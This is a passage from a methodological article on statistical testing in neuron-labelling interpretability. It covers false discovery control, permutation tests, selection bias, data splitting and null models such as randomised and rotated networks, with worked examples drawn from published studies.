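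Nested concepts make the list harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to dogs, its associations with "animal" and "spaniel" are usually real, so they count as true discoveries. Suppose a list of 1,000 pairs has 50 false ones, and the 950 true ones are 50 distinct findings repeated under different names. The false discovery rate is 5%, but the list has as many false pairs as distinct true findings. This matters wherever labels form a hierarchy. For example, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses Fisher's exact test and Benjamini–Hochberg to match features of single-cell models with terms from the Gene Ontology, whose broad terms contain narrower ones.

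Correlated tests also weaken the guarantee itself. Kluger and Owen explain in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* (2021) that the proof covers independent tests and a form of positive dependence, but not two-sided tests of correlated statistics. Under arbitrary dependence among m tests, the false discovery rate can be up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m times q. For 512,000 tests the sum is 13.7, so running the procedure at a nominal 5% guarantees only that the rate is at most 69%. Researchers can restore the 5% guarantee by running the procedure at 0.05 / 13.7 = 0.0036, but this substantially reduces power, according to *Dependence correction of multiple tests with applications to sparsity* (2019).

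The worst case may be rare in practice. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, prove that for normal test statistics the extra factor doesn't grow with the number of tests, provided that the correlation between two tests decays fast enough with the distance between them in the list. The proof offers limited reassurance here because neurons in a layer, unlike positions along a chromosome, generally aren't ordered that way.

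Even when the average share of false discoveries is low, individual searches can also have a large share. Kluger and Owen ran 25,000 simulations of 22,283 tests at q = 0.1, and the average share stayed below 0.1 for every pattern of correlation they tried. The share was usually close to its average when tests were correlated only within blocks of 100. When three common factors affected tests throughout the list, with strengths taken from gene-expression data, most runs had few false discoveries but some had a very large share.

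Small families of nested concepts probably resemble the blocks. A property that affects most neurons, such as a photograph's brightness or a sentence's length, would act more like a common factor. Kluger and Owen find the bursts most alarming when real associations are scarce, and suggest estimating and removing the common factors before testing.

Another approach accounts for the correlations between neurons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method called knockoffs to test which of 512 sparse-autoencoder features carry information about the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about sentiment. A classifier receives the features and the copies together, and a feature counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds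 its copy's by a large enough margin. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features.

The other 75% are not necessarily noise or spurious correlations, although Enkhbayar concludes that they are. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond the other features. If two features both track praise in a review, each may fail because the other makes it redundant. A feature can also fail because there is too little data. The guarantee for the 129 is also less certain, because Enkhbayar generates the knockoff copies from a normal distribution, which fits sparse activations poorly.

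### Shuffling the labels and recording the maximum

The researcher can also measure what chance produces in her own data. Crosse, Foxe and Molholm (2024), in *PERMUTOOLS*, describe the general procedure, which takes the following form for neurons and concepts:

1. Shuffle the photographs' labels, so that each photograph receives the complete set of labels of another.
2. Compute the score of all 512,000 pairs and record only the highest.
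3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Use the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the threshold for the real scores.

This controls the family-wise error rate because a false positive occurs somewhere exactly when the highest chance score exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, points out. Because the shuffle moves complete sets of labels, "dog" and "animal" still occur together and correlated neurons remain correlated, so the maxima already reflect how much the tests overlap. In the simulations of *Significant subgraph mining*, a correction of this type stayed closest to the intended error rate of 5%, while Bonferroni was the strictest.

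Using the maximum also takes less computation, because 1,000 shuffles are enough to estimate its 95th percentile. If the researcher instead estimated a p-value for each pair by shuffling and then applied Bonferroni, she would need more than 10 million shuffles, since B shuffles can't give a p-value below 1 / (B + 1).

Using one threshold for all pairs can reject real matches for common concepts when other concepts are much rarer. Suppose that in a tenth of the 512,000 pairs, the neuron is active on 20 photographs and the concept appears in 20. In about a third of the shuffles, at least one of these pairs would reach a correlation of 0.148, so the threshold for every pair would be at least that high. A common concept with a real correlation of 0.10 would then fail, even though such a concept rarely exceeds 0.05 by chance. The researcher can avoid this by first converting each score to an exact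 p-value, then recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

Shuffling labels is valid only if any photograph could equally well have had any other photograph's labels. This is false for neighbouring video frames or tokens from the same text, because they resemble one another. For such data, a researcher should keep the labels from each video or text together and shuffle them as whole blocks.

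### A search through 2,304 neurons and 6,947 diagnoses

A correction works only if the p-values that go into it are valid. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, January 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It describes a search for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. The network predicted four outcomes of emergency-department visits: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these (a "critical outcome"), and admission to hospital. It has 2,304 neurons, in 12 layers of 192. The concepts were 6,947 diagnostic codes on three levels, including 24 broad categories such as transport accidents.

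Knauer and Rodner calculated the mutual information between each neuron's activations and each code, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. From this they derived two scores. The surprisal of a neuron for a code is −ln(s), where s is the share of neurons whose mutual information with that code is at least as high. The selectivity is the surprisal for one code divided by the sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes. With N neurons and C codes, the combined p-value is

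p = min(1, 2NC × min(s, (1 − selectivity)^(C−1)))

The factor NC is the Bonferroni correction, and the 2 allows for testing two scores.

The surprisal can never make a pair significant. The top-ranked neuron for a code has s = 1/N, the lowest possible value, and multiplying by 2NC gives 2C, which is far above 1. N cancels, so adding neurons doesn't help. Some neuron has to rank first for every code, even one that no neuron encodes, so even the highest possible surprisal, ln(2,304) = 7.74, isn't evidence of a match. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines significance.

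For each task, they reported the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. The published p-values match a calculation that counts all 6,947 codes as tests but computes selectivity over only the 24 broad codes. If the p-values were calculated this way, the published figures also determine each neuron's rank and its average surprisal for the other 23 broad codes.

| Task | Code | Rank for the code | Selectivity | Average surprisal, other codes | p-value |
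|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospital admission | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Two of the four tasks have a significant pair, and both pairs would stay significant after a further correction for testing four tasks. If Knauer and Rodner had counted only the 24 broad codes as tests, the pair for death in hospital would have a p-value of about 0.003 instead of 0.89. Counting all the codes is better because they searched all of them.

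The only neuron that ranks first for its code is the least significant of the four. A neuron must have a selectivity of at least about 0.59 to be significant, but one that ranked first for one code and had the expected surprisal of 1 for each of the others would have a selectivity of 7.74 / 30.74 = 0.25. A significant neuron therefore has to be unusually uninformative about nearly all the other codes. The intensive-care neuron's average surprisal of 0.10 means that, for a typical other code, about 90% of neurons have at least as much mutual information with that code as it does.

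The formula for selectivity assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different codes are independent, which would make 23 such low ranks together extremely improbable. But a neuron whose activations hardly vary would rank low for all the codes that other neurons track. It would then need only one high rank by luck, most likely for a rare code whose mutual information is mostly noise. If the ranks for a rare code were random, each of the about 230 neurons in the lowest tenth would have a 5 in 2,304 chance of reaching the top five, so on average 0.5 of them would. With a few rare codes, a neuron-code pair like this would be likely even in a network with no selective neurons.

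This calculation doesn't prove that the two significant pairs arose by chance, but it shows that a p-value of two in a million could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because it allows for dependence between tests, whereas this dependence makes each individual p-value invalid. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption among their limitations, and give layers and the hierarchy of codes as reasons to doubt it.

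*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), their April follow-up, replaces the formula with shuffling. It uses the mutual information itself, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, instead of its rank. Selectivity is now the share of a neuron's total mutual information that belongs to one code. Each shuffle applies to all the codes together, which preserves the hierarchy, and each score is compared with the distribution of the maximum score under shuffling. A Bonferroni step still combines the two scores. The paper also drops codes with fewer than 100 occurrences, leaving 660.

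Fewer than 1% of neurons were significant. Among the best pairs, codes such as heart failure, obesity, and mental and behavioural disorders replaced congenital malformations and transport accidents. Besides using a better test, the researchers switched to a newer TabPFN with 24 layers, different training samples and a different score, so the change in pairs doesn't show that the January ones were false. The April p-values are more credible because they don't require independence between codes or between neurons.

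### Significant but weak

A search can also mislead in the opposite direction. With enough inputs, even a negligible association is significant. For an unrelated neuron, AUROC has a standard error of about

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

where n₁ inputs have the concept and n₀ don't. With 5,000 positives among 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.0043, so an AUROC of 0.508 is significant at the 0.05 level, though it is barely above the 0.5 that chance would give.

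| Images with the concept, of 50,000 | Lowest significant AUROC, one test | Lowest significant AUROC, Bonferroni for 512,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.525 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.508 | 0.523 |

Correcting for half a million tests raises the AUROC needed for significance for the common concept only from 0.508 to 0.523. The table also shows why p-values can't be used to rank concepts of different prevalence. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.70 for a concept in 50 images fails the corrected test, while one with an AUROC of 0.53 for a concept in 5,000 images passes. The first is the stronger match in the sample, though its AUROC estimate is less certain.

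Crosse and colleagues note that a p-value doesn't measure the strength of an effect and recommend reporting the effect size with it. A p-value also doesn't show what the neuron does in the network. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which Benjamini–Hochberg selected 39 features of a language model for one task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked the example after seeing the results, but they also found that, on prompts held back for testing, features selected by estimated effect changed the output more than features selected by correlation.

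A researcher can make a significant result more informative by testing for more than the mere presence of an association. Hemerik gives the example of a null hypothesis that a mean lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For a neuron, the researcher could decide in advance that an AUROC below 0.8 is too weak to count as detection, and test whether the population score exceeds 0.8. An AUROC of 0.508 would then fail the test however many images she had. She would still need to correct for testing 512,000 pairs, and the highest scores in the search would still tend to overestimate the population scores.

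## Why is the best match's score too high?

The highest score in a search is usually too high because each sample score is the population score plus an error, and picking the highest favours labels whose error happened to be positive. Selection bias is the average amount by which the winning label's sample score exceeds its population score.

Suppose that ten candidate labels for the dog neuron all have a population IoU of 0.25. With 10,000 photographs, each sample IoU has a standard error of about 0.028, which is roughly how far it typically falls from 0.25. If the ten errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is 1.54 standard errors above zero on average, so

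expected best IoU = 0.25 + 1.54 × 0.028 ≈ 0.29

Each of the ten scores is right on average. The bias comes only from reporting the highest.

| Equally good candidates | 2,500 photographs | 10,000 photographs | 40,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The true value is 0.25 in every cell. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles the bias, and so does using a quarter as many photographs. Real candidates share photographs, so their errors are partly correlated. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias for 10 candidates would shrink from 0.043 to 0.030.

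The bias also depends on how far the best label is ahead of the others. Suppose one label has a population IoU of 0.25 and the other nine are all lower by the same amount, with the same standard error. If the gap is 0.056, one of the nine still gets the highest score about a third of the time, and the highest score is too high by 0.025 on average. If the gap is 0.112, one of the nine gets the highest score about 2% of the time, and the bias is only 0.002. Correcting the score therefore matters mainly when the gap is narrow, and in that case the chosen label may also be wrong.

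### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping or circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* defines it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In one example, a group of biological neurons shows no average change after an intervention. The researchers then divide the neurons by their activity before the intervention and find that the quiet ones became more active. Noise alone would produce this result, because a neuron that happened to measure low the first time will usually measure closer to its average the second time.

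Two papers made the problem widely known in 2009. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues questioned reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures, arguing that neither measurement was reliable enough for such high values. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated the correlations. More than half had correlated the measure with each voxel, a small cube of the brain image, and reported the average of only those voxels that passed a threshold.

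With 16 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 0.001 level. Among 10,000 voxels unrelated to the personality measure, about five would pass by chance with a positive correlation, and their average correlation would be above 0.74 even though the true correlation is zero. *The Failure of Blobology* mentions an especially odd finding that Vul noticed, a high correlation between brain activity and how fast people walked out of the scanner room.

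Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* that the problem went beyond correlations. They ran widely used analyses on pure noise and found spurious effects when they used the same data for both selection and analysis.

Researchers can double dip, or select and test on the same data, without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how they may alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months until they lose track of which came first. The usual remedy is to select on one dataset and test on another. For example, *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* used new data to measure activity at brain locations taken from an earlier study.

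### A p-value calculated after the search

Neuron labelling often has the same structure. Bykov and colleagues added a significance test to their method because they worried that the small IoUs in Network Dissection could be random. For each neuron, they search 1,473 concepts (1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories) for the one with the highest AUROC on 50,000 photographs. They then run a Mann–Whitney test on the same photographs to check whether activations tend to differ between those with and without the concept. In one of their figures, a poor label for a neuron has a p-value of 0.35, while the labels chosen by their method all have p-values below 0.005.

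A neuron's chosen label would probably have a p-value below 0.005 even if the neuron were unrelated to every concept. Among 1,473 independent, unrelated concepts, the probability that at least one has a p-value below 0.005 is 1 − 0.995^1473, or 99.9%. The concept with the highest AUROC doesn't always have the lowest p-value, but the 1,000 classes, with 50 photographs each, are enough to give that concept a p-value below 0.005 more than 90% of the time. Neither the paper nor its appendix corrects for searching across so many concepts.

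A correction would probably change few of the paper's conclusions. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 photographs, an unrelated neuron's AUROC has a standard error of 0.041, so the highest AUROC among 1,000 such concepts would be about 0.63. An AUROC of 0.95 is 11 standard errors above 0.5, far more than a Bonferroni correction for all 1,473 concepts would require.

Bykov and colleagues also tested neurons on new photographs. For each of 46 classes in another dataset, Caltech101, they found the neuron with the highest AUROC for a matching ImageNet concept. They used those 46 neurons to classify the Caltech101 photographs without further training. Across four networks, accuracy was between 40% and 63%, compared with about 2% for guessing. The neurons' association with these concepts therefore carries over to photographs that weren't used to choose the neurons.

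The reported AUROCs may still be somewhat too high, and the search may favour rare concepts. For an unrelated neuron, the AUROC's standard error is 0.041 for a class with 50 photographs but only 0.013 for a category with 500, so the class is more likely to score high by chance. This could explain why the researchers found that single classes usually had the highest AUROC, but the neurons may really be that specific. The scores on the original photographs don't distinguish these explanations.

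### Longer labels

Some methods search for labels that combine several concepts, such as "water OR river". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to do this with AND, OR and NOT. They labelled 512 units of a ResNet18 scene classifier with formulas built from 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit's label changed from "bullring" (IoU 0.05) to a list of sports fields that excludes football fields (IoU 0.17).

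The best achievable IoU can't fall as the maximum formula length increases. Formulas of up to two concepts include all one-concept formulas, so "water OR river" replaces "water" only if its IoU is higher. Mu and Andreas report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the 68% increase in average IoU, but this is weak evidence that longer labels describe the neurons better, because allowing longer formulas was almost certain to raise the average.

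The number of possible formulas grows very quickly. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a formula for it, assuming that no concept appears twice and that the search adds concepts one at a time. With C concepts, c ways of connecting them and a maximum length of n, the number is

Σ (from k = 1 to n) c^(k−1) × C × (C − 1) × … × (C − k + 1)

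| Maximum length | Formulas from 1,105 concepts, with OR, AND and AND NOT |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 |
| 2 | 3.7 million |
| 3 | 12 billion |
| 10 | 5 × 10³⁴ |

Many of the possible formulas are equivalent, such as "water OR river" and "river OR water". Mu and Andreas also examine only a small fraction of them, because their beam search extends only the ten best formulas at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula. They found that when concepts overlap, 10–40% of the labels from beam search were not the best available. A better search finds a higher IoU on the images it uses, but part of the gain may again be luck.

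The dog neuron shows how chance can lengthen a label. It is active on 140 of the 9,900 photographs without a dog. Suppose the dataset also has 1,000 rare concepts, each present in four of those photographs and unrelated to the neuron. By chance, about 54 of them will include one photograph that activates the neuron, and about one will include two. Adding such a concept with OR raises the IoU, because it adds at least one active photograph for every three inactive ones, a higher ratio than the current IoU of 0.25. A search could add the concept with two active photographs and eight of those with one:

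IoU = (60 + 2 + 8) / (240 + 2 + 24) = 70 / 266 = 0.26

On a new set of 10,000 photographs, the nine added concepts would cover another 36 photographs, but on average only about 0.5 of a photograph among those 36 would activate the neuron. The longer label's IoU would be 60.5 / 275.5 = 0.22, lower than the 0.25 for "dog" alone, even though the longer label scored higher on the old photographs.

Several results suggest that Mu and Andreas found more than noise. Concepts picked by chance wouldn't usually all be sports fields, for example. They inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were matched with at least some unrelated concepts, either because the units really do respond to several things or because the search added concepts by chance.

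They also used some labels to predict how changes to an image would affect the network. One unit that contributes to the class "swimming hole" has a label for water that isn't blue, and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in several networks. This tests the labels on new inputs, but only for a few chosen examples. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises the work for not systematically validating that the rules reflect the model.

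Labels that belong to just one unit are weaker evidence of specialised units than Mu and Andreas suggest. In their study, only 42% of labels were unique in this way when each was a single concept, but the share was 97% with up to three concepts and 100% with up to ten. With 12 billion formulas to choose from, two units would rarely receive the same label even if their activations were random.

The risk of overfitting is probably greater in their language experiment, which used over 4,000 concepts, mostly the presence of particular words, on 10,000 pairs of sentences. The IoU was still rising at more than 30 concepts per label. That could mean the neurons follow complicated rules or the search was fitting chance patterns in those sentences.

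A researcher can tell these apart by choosing the best formula of each length on one half of the data and computing its IoU on the other half. If longer formulas describe the neuron better, the IoU on the second half will rise too. If it stays level or falls while the IoU on the first half keeps rising, the extra concepts are fitting noise. She can then choose the length with the highest IoU on the second half, but she needs a third set of data to estimate that formula's score. Running the same search on shuffled labels would also show how much IoU increases with length by chance.

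### Choosing on one part and scoring on another

Data splitting removes selection bias by using different data to choose the match and to score it:

1. Divide the photographs at random into two parts. Keep frames from one video, or near-copies of one photograph, in the same part.
2. Use the first part to choose the neuron, the label, the threshold and the type of score. Record the threshold as a raw activation.
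3. Compute the score of the chosen pair on the second part, without changing any of these choices.

If the researcher splits the 10,000 photographs in half and picks whichever of the ten equally good labels has the highest IoU on the first half, that label's IoU will average about 0.31 on that half. Its IoU on the second half will average about 0.25, because those photographs had no influence on the choice.

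Splitting the photographs leaves fewer in each half, which raises the standard error from 0.028 to 0.040. Splitting is still worthwhile with ten equally good labels, because the winner's score on all 10,000 photographs has a typical error of 0.046 once the bias is included. But if one label is much better than the others, there is almost no bias to remove, and using all the photographs gives a more accurate estimate. The researcher usually doesn't know in advance which case applies. If she has too few photographs to split, she can instead use a wider interval that holds for all candidate labels at once.

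Splitting can also leave too few examples of a rare concept. If only 20 photographs show a bidet, each half will have about ten. One solution is to collect new photographs of only the candidate concepts that remain after the first stage, which requires much less labelling than enlarging the whole dataset.

Selection bias returns if the researcher uses the held-out scores to choose which neurons to report. Suppose she uses the first half of the data to choose a label for each of 512 neurons, computes all 512 scores on the second half, and presents the five highest. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the five highest are likely to be too high. She can avoid this by reporting all the scores, or by using the first half to choose the five neurons.

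Splitting the dataset protects against chance patterns in the sample, but not against missing concepts or systematic labelling errors, because both halves share those faults. For example, if "African chameleon" is the best available label for a neuron that responds to Chinese watermarks, that label may have a high AUROC in both halves.

### New photographs for 64 neurons

Two studies of a neuron-labelling method called Concept Induction tested its labels on new photographs. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) trained an image network to recognise ten types of scene from the ADE20K dataset and labelled the 64 neurons in a late layer. For each neuron, they compared images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation with images that produced at most 20%. A logic program then searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for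 a label that separated the two groups.

Fourteen neurons never activated, and the other 50 received labels. Every label was at least 96% accurate on the images used for the search. The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and ran most of the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, and only 20 of the 50 labels passed.

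| Label | Correct on original images | New images of the concept that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 99.4% | 88.7% |
| flooring and fluorescent tube | 100.0% | 38.3% |
| plank and casserole | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| paper towels and jar | 99.9% | 0.0% |

These drops may have causes other than selection bias. The strongly activating images were the smaller group, so a label could classify most examples correctly just by being absent from the other images. The Google images also look different from those in ADE20K. Most of the crosswalk images that failed to activate the neuron were computer-generated. Even so, high scores on the original images did not predict which labels would pass.

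Dalal and colleagues had set aside 20% of the Google images for a final test. For each of the 20 confirmed neurons, they used a Mann–Whitney test to compare activations on images of the neuron's concept with activations on images of other concepts. The difference was significant for 19 neurons, and for 17 after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. Because these images weren't used to choose or confirm the labels, the p-values don't have the flaw described above. On average, a neuron activated for 93% of the images of its concept, both at confirmation and in the final test.

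*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure with another dataset (SUN2012) and another network. Of 64 neurons, 32 had confirmed labels, and 29 of those showed a significant difference on the held-out images. The other three were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field". A Bonferroni correction would leave 26 significant.

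This final test also shows selection bias on a small scale. All 32 neurons had reached 80% at the confirmation stage, but five fell below it on the held-out images. The four neurons confirmed at exactly 80% dropped to an average of 75%. With only 20 held-out images per label, some of these changes could be chance, but a drop is expected after choosing neurons by a cut-off.

Images of other concepts also activated the confirmed neurons, 16% to 85% of the time in the 2024 study and 23% to 78% in the 2025 study. The 85% figure is for a neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between two carriageways. Images of central reservations activated it 96% of the time, so the difference is real, but a neuron this active would reach the 80% cut-off with many unrelated labels.

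The percentages depend on the activation threshold. The table captions in the 2024 study give a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum, but *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, a follow-up, lists the same percentages for any activation above zero. A stricter threshold lowers the percentages sharply, as with the "buffet" neuron from the same paper. For the "building" neuron, the share of other images that activate it falls from 72% at a threshold of zero to 2% at 60% of the maximum.

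## What should a score be compared with?

To judge whether an IoU of 0.25 is high, we need to know what score to expect if the neuron doesn't correspond to the concept. A null model provides that expected score. It keeps most of the experiment the same but removes one thing, such as the link between photographs and labels, or the effects of training. Because null models remove different things, a score can be far above the one expected under one null model but no higher than the one expected under another.

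| Null model | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Each photograph gets another photograph's labels | Is there any association between the neuron and the concept? |
| Randomised network | Random numbers replace the trained weights | Did training create the association? |
| Rotated layer | Random weighted sums of neurons replace the neurons | Is this neuron special among the layer's directions? |
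| Control concept | Another concept's labels replace the original ones | Is the match specific to this concept? |

The dog neuron's IoU of 0.25 is far higher than shuffled labels produce. Shuffled labels overlap with its activity on 2 photographs on average, an IoU of 2 / 298 = 0.007. In more than 99% of shuffles the overlap is 6 or fewer, an IoU of at most 0.02. This rules out coincidence if the neuron and concept were chosen in advance. An untrained network could still have a neuron like this, or the neuron could respond to furry animals in general.

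Testing a control concept takes little more computation than the shuffle, because only the labels change. In the earlier example with cats, the dog neuron's IoU for "cat" was 0.07. That is ten times the shuffled value but less than a third of the IoU for "dog", so the neuron also responds to cats, but less strongly. An unrelated concept such as "bridge" would probably score about 0.007, the same as the shuffle, and so add little information. A good control is as similar to the original concept as the available labels allow, and about as common, because prevalence limits IoU. Concepts that often occur together, like airplanes and sky, also need the conditional tests described earlier.

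### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT whose weights are random. The network processes 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaging over tokens gives one vector per sentence in each layer. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these vectors vary most. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 between a component and the review's sentiment is enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some components reach this threshold even though the network has learned nothing. The paper deliberately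 omits a multiple-testing correction and says these correlations would probably not survive one.

In the same demonstration, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, also predicts with some success the sentiment of sentences it wasn't trained on. This can happen because the random network gives each word a fixed random vector. Every "terrible" therefore shifts the sentence's average in a similar direction, and the probe can learn which directions go with bad reviews. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove this association, because it is real, but it comes from the words rather than from anything BERT learned.

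### Testing against randomised networks

To find out whether training matters, the paper's appendix applies the same analysis to the trained network and to B randomised copies. If T is the score of the trained network, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

The formula counts the trained network as one more draw. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1 / (B + 1). The test is valid for any B, but this probability is also the smallest p-value it can give, about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. Without the 1, the p-value would be zero whenever no randomised network reached T, which no finite number of draws can justify.

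The appendix uses probes on whole layers, with B = 100 in each experiment.

| Information | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, 1,000 sentences | BERT | Every layer is far above guessing | No layer is significantly higher |
| Parts of speech, 500 sentences | BERT | Layers are above always choosing the commonest tag | Only the middle layers are significantly higher |
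| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Even the word embeddings are far above guessing | The final layers are significantly higher |

The trained network's advantage on sentiment grows in the later layers, and a test with more sentences might detect it, so the sentiment result doesn't prove that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment. Layers that fail the part-of-speech test still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the identity of the words and remains after random layers process them.

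For the place names, the randomised networks keep the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and only the later weights are random. The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduces this to about 38%. The trained network's final layers score about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training the later layers also helps. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested the contribution of training as a whole.

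A p-value from 100 draws doesn't measure how large that gap is. A score 3 standard deviations above all the random networks would get the same p-value, 0.0099, as one 25 above them, so papers should report the gap as well. A hundred draws are also too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would take at least 239.

To apply this test to the dog neuron, the researcher can compare the highest IoU for "dog" among all 512 neurons in the trained network with the highest in each randomised network. Comparing neuron 37 across networks would not work, because the neurons share only their position. If three of 100 randomised networks reach 0.25, the p-value is 4 / 101 = 0.04. Using the highest score in every network also accounts for choosing the best match from 512 neurons. The activation threshold should be a percentile, such as the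 top 2%, because raw activations are not comparable between networks with different weights.

Training checkpoints offer a finer comparison than random weights. Bau and colleagues found that detectors of objects and parts began to appear in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. The baseline network was trained for 300,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues also followed individual units and found two that detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. A unit labelled "airplane" in a trained network may therefore have had a different label earlier in training.

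### Rotating a layer

A neuron's score can beat the scores from shuffled labels and randomised networks even if the neuron matches concepts no better than other directions in its layer. If most directions in a layer matched some concept, the neurons would too, just because they are directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that single units were no more interpretable than random combinations of units.

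Bau and colleagues compared the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a network trained to recognise scenes, with a random rotation of those channels. Each rotated channel is a weighted sum of the 256 original ones, and the rotation preserves all lengths and angles. They ran Network Dissection on both sets and counted the distinct concepts that had a detector. The rotated channels had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. The count fell gradually as they turned the axes further towards the full rotation.

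The rotated layer contains the same information. If the rest of the network first reverses the rotation, its output doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use a rotated layer by retraining the later layers of a scene classifier that started at 50.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

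A rotation can destroy detectors while preserving information. Suppose the 512 neurons in the dog neuron's layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and only the dog neuron correlates with "dog", at 0.42. In a random direction, the squared weights of the 512 neurons add to 1, so the dog neuron's weight is typically about 1 / √512 = 0.044. The direction's correlation with "dog" is about 0.044 × 0.42 = 0.02. The best of 512 rotated directions would reach only about 0.06.

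If the association is instead spread at random over all 512 neurons, with a typical correlation of 0.02 each, a rotation would make no difference on average. In both cases the squared correlations add up to 0.42² ≈ 0.18, and under these assumptions no rotation changes that total. Rotation therefore tests how concentrated the information is in single neurons, not how much of it the layer contains.

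Bau and colleagues' result is good evidence that the neurons in these networks, as a group, match human concepts better than random directions do, but it is weaker evidence about any one neuron. About a fifth as many concepts still had a detector after rotation, so random directions can also exceed an IoU of 0.04. To claim that a particular neuron is special, a researcher should compare its IoU with the highest IoU for the same concept in each of many random rotations, which requires no retraining. A neuron that exceeds these scores may still not be the best direction for the concept. For example, a direction chosen to detect dogs could score higher than both the neuron and the random directions.

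The result seems to conflict with the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did. But the two studies used different networks and different measurements. People in the BERT study saw only the strongest inputs, whereas IoU covers the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found one rotated direction whose top images consistently showed heads, yet its IoU for "head" was lower than that of the best single unit. A researcher who looked only at top images might therefore have found no difference between neurons and random directions in AlexNet either.

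Training can have an effect similar to rotating the axes. AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, had significantly fewer detectors than AlexNet trained without it, even though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared with about 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. On their project page, they describe interpretable units as "just a hint" that networks separate concepts, and say that the relationship between the two is not yet fully understood.

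### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

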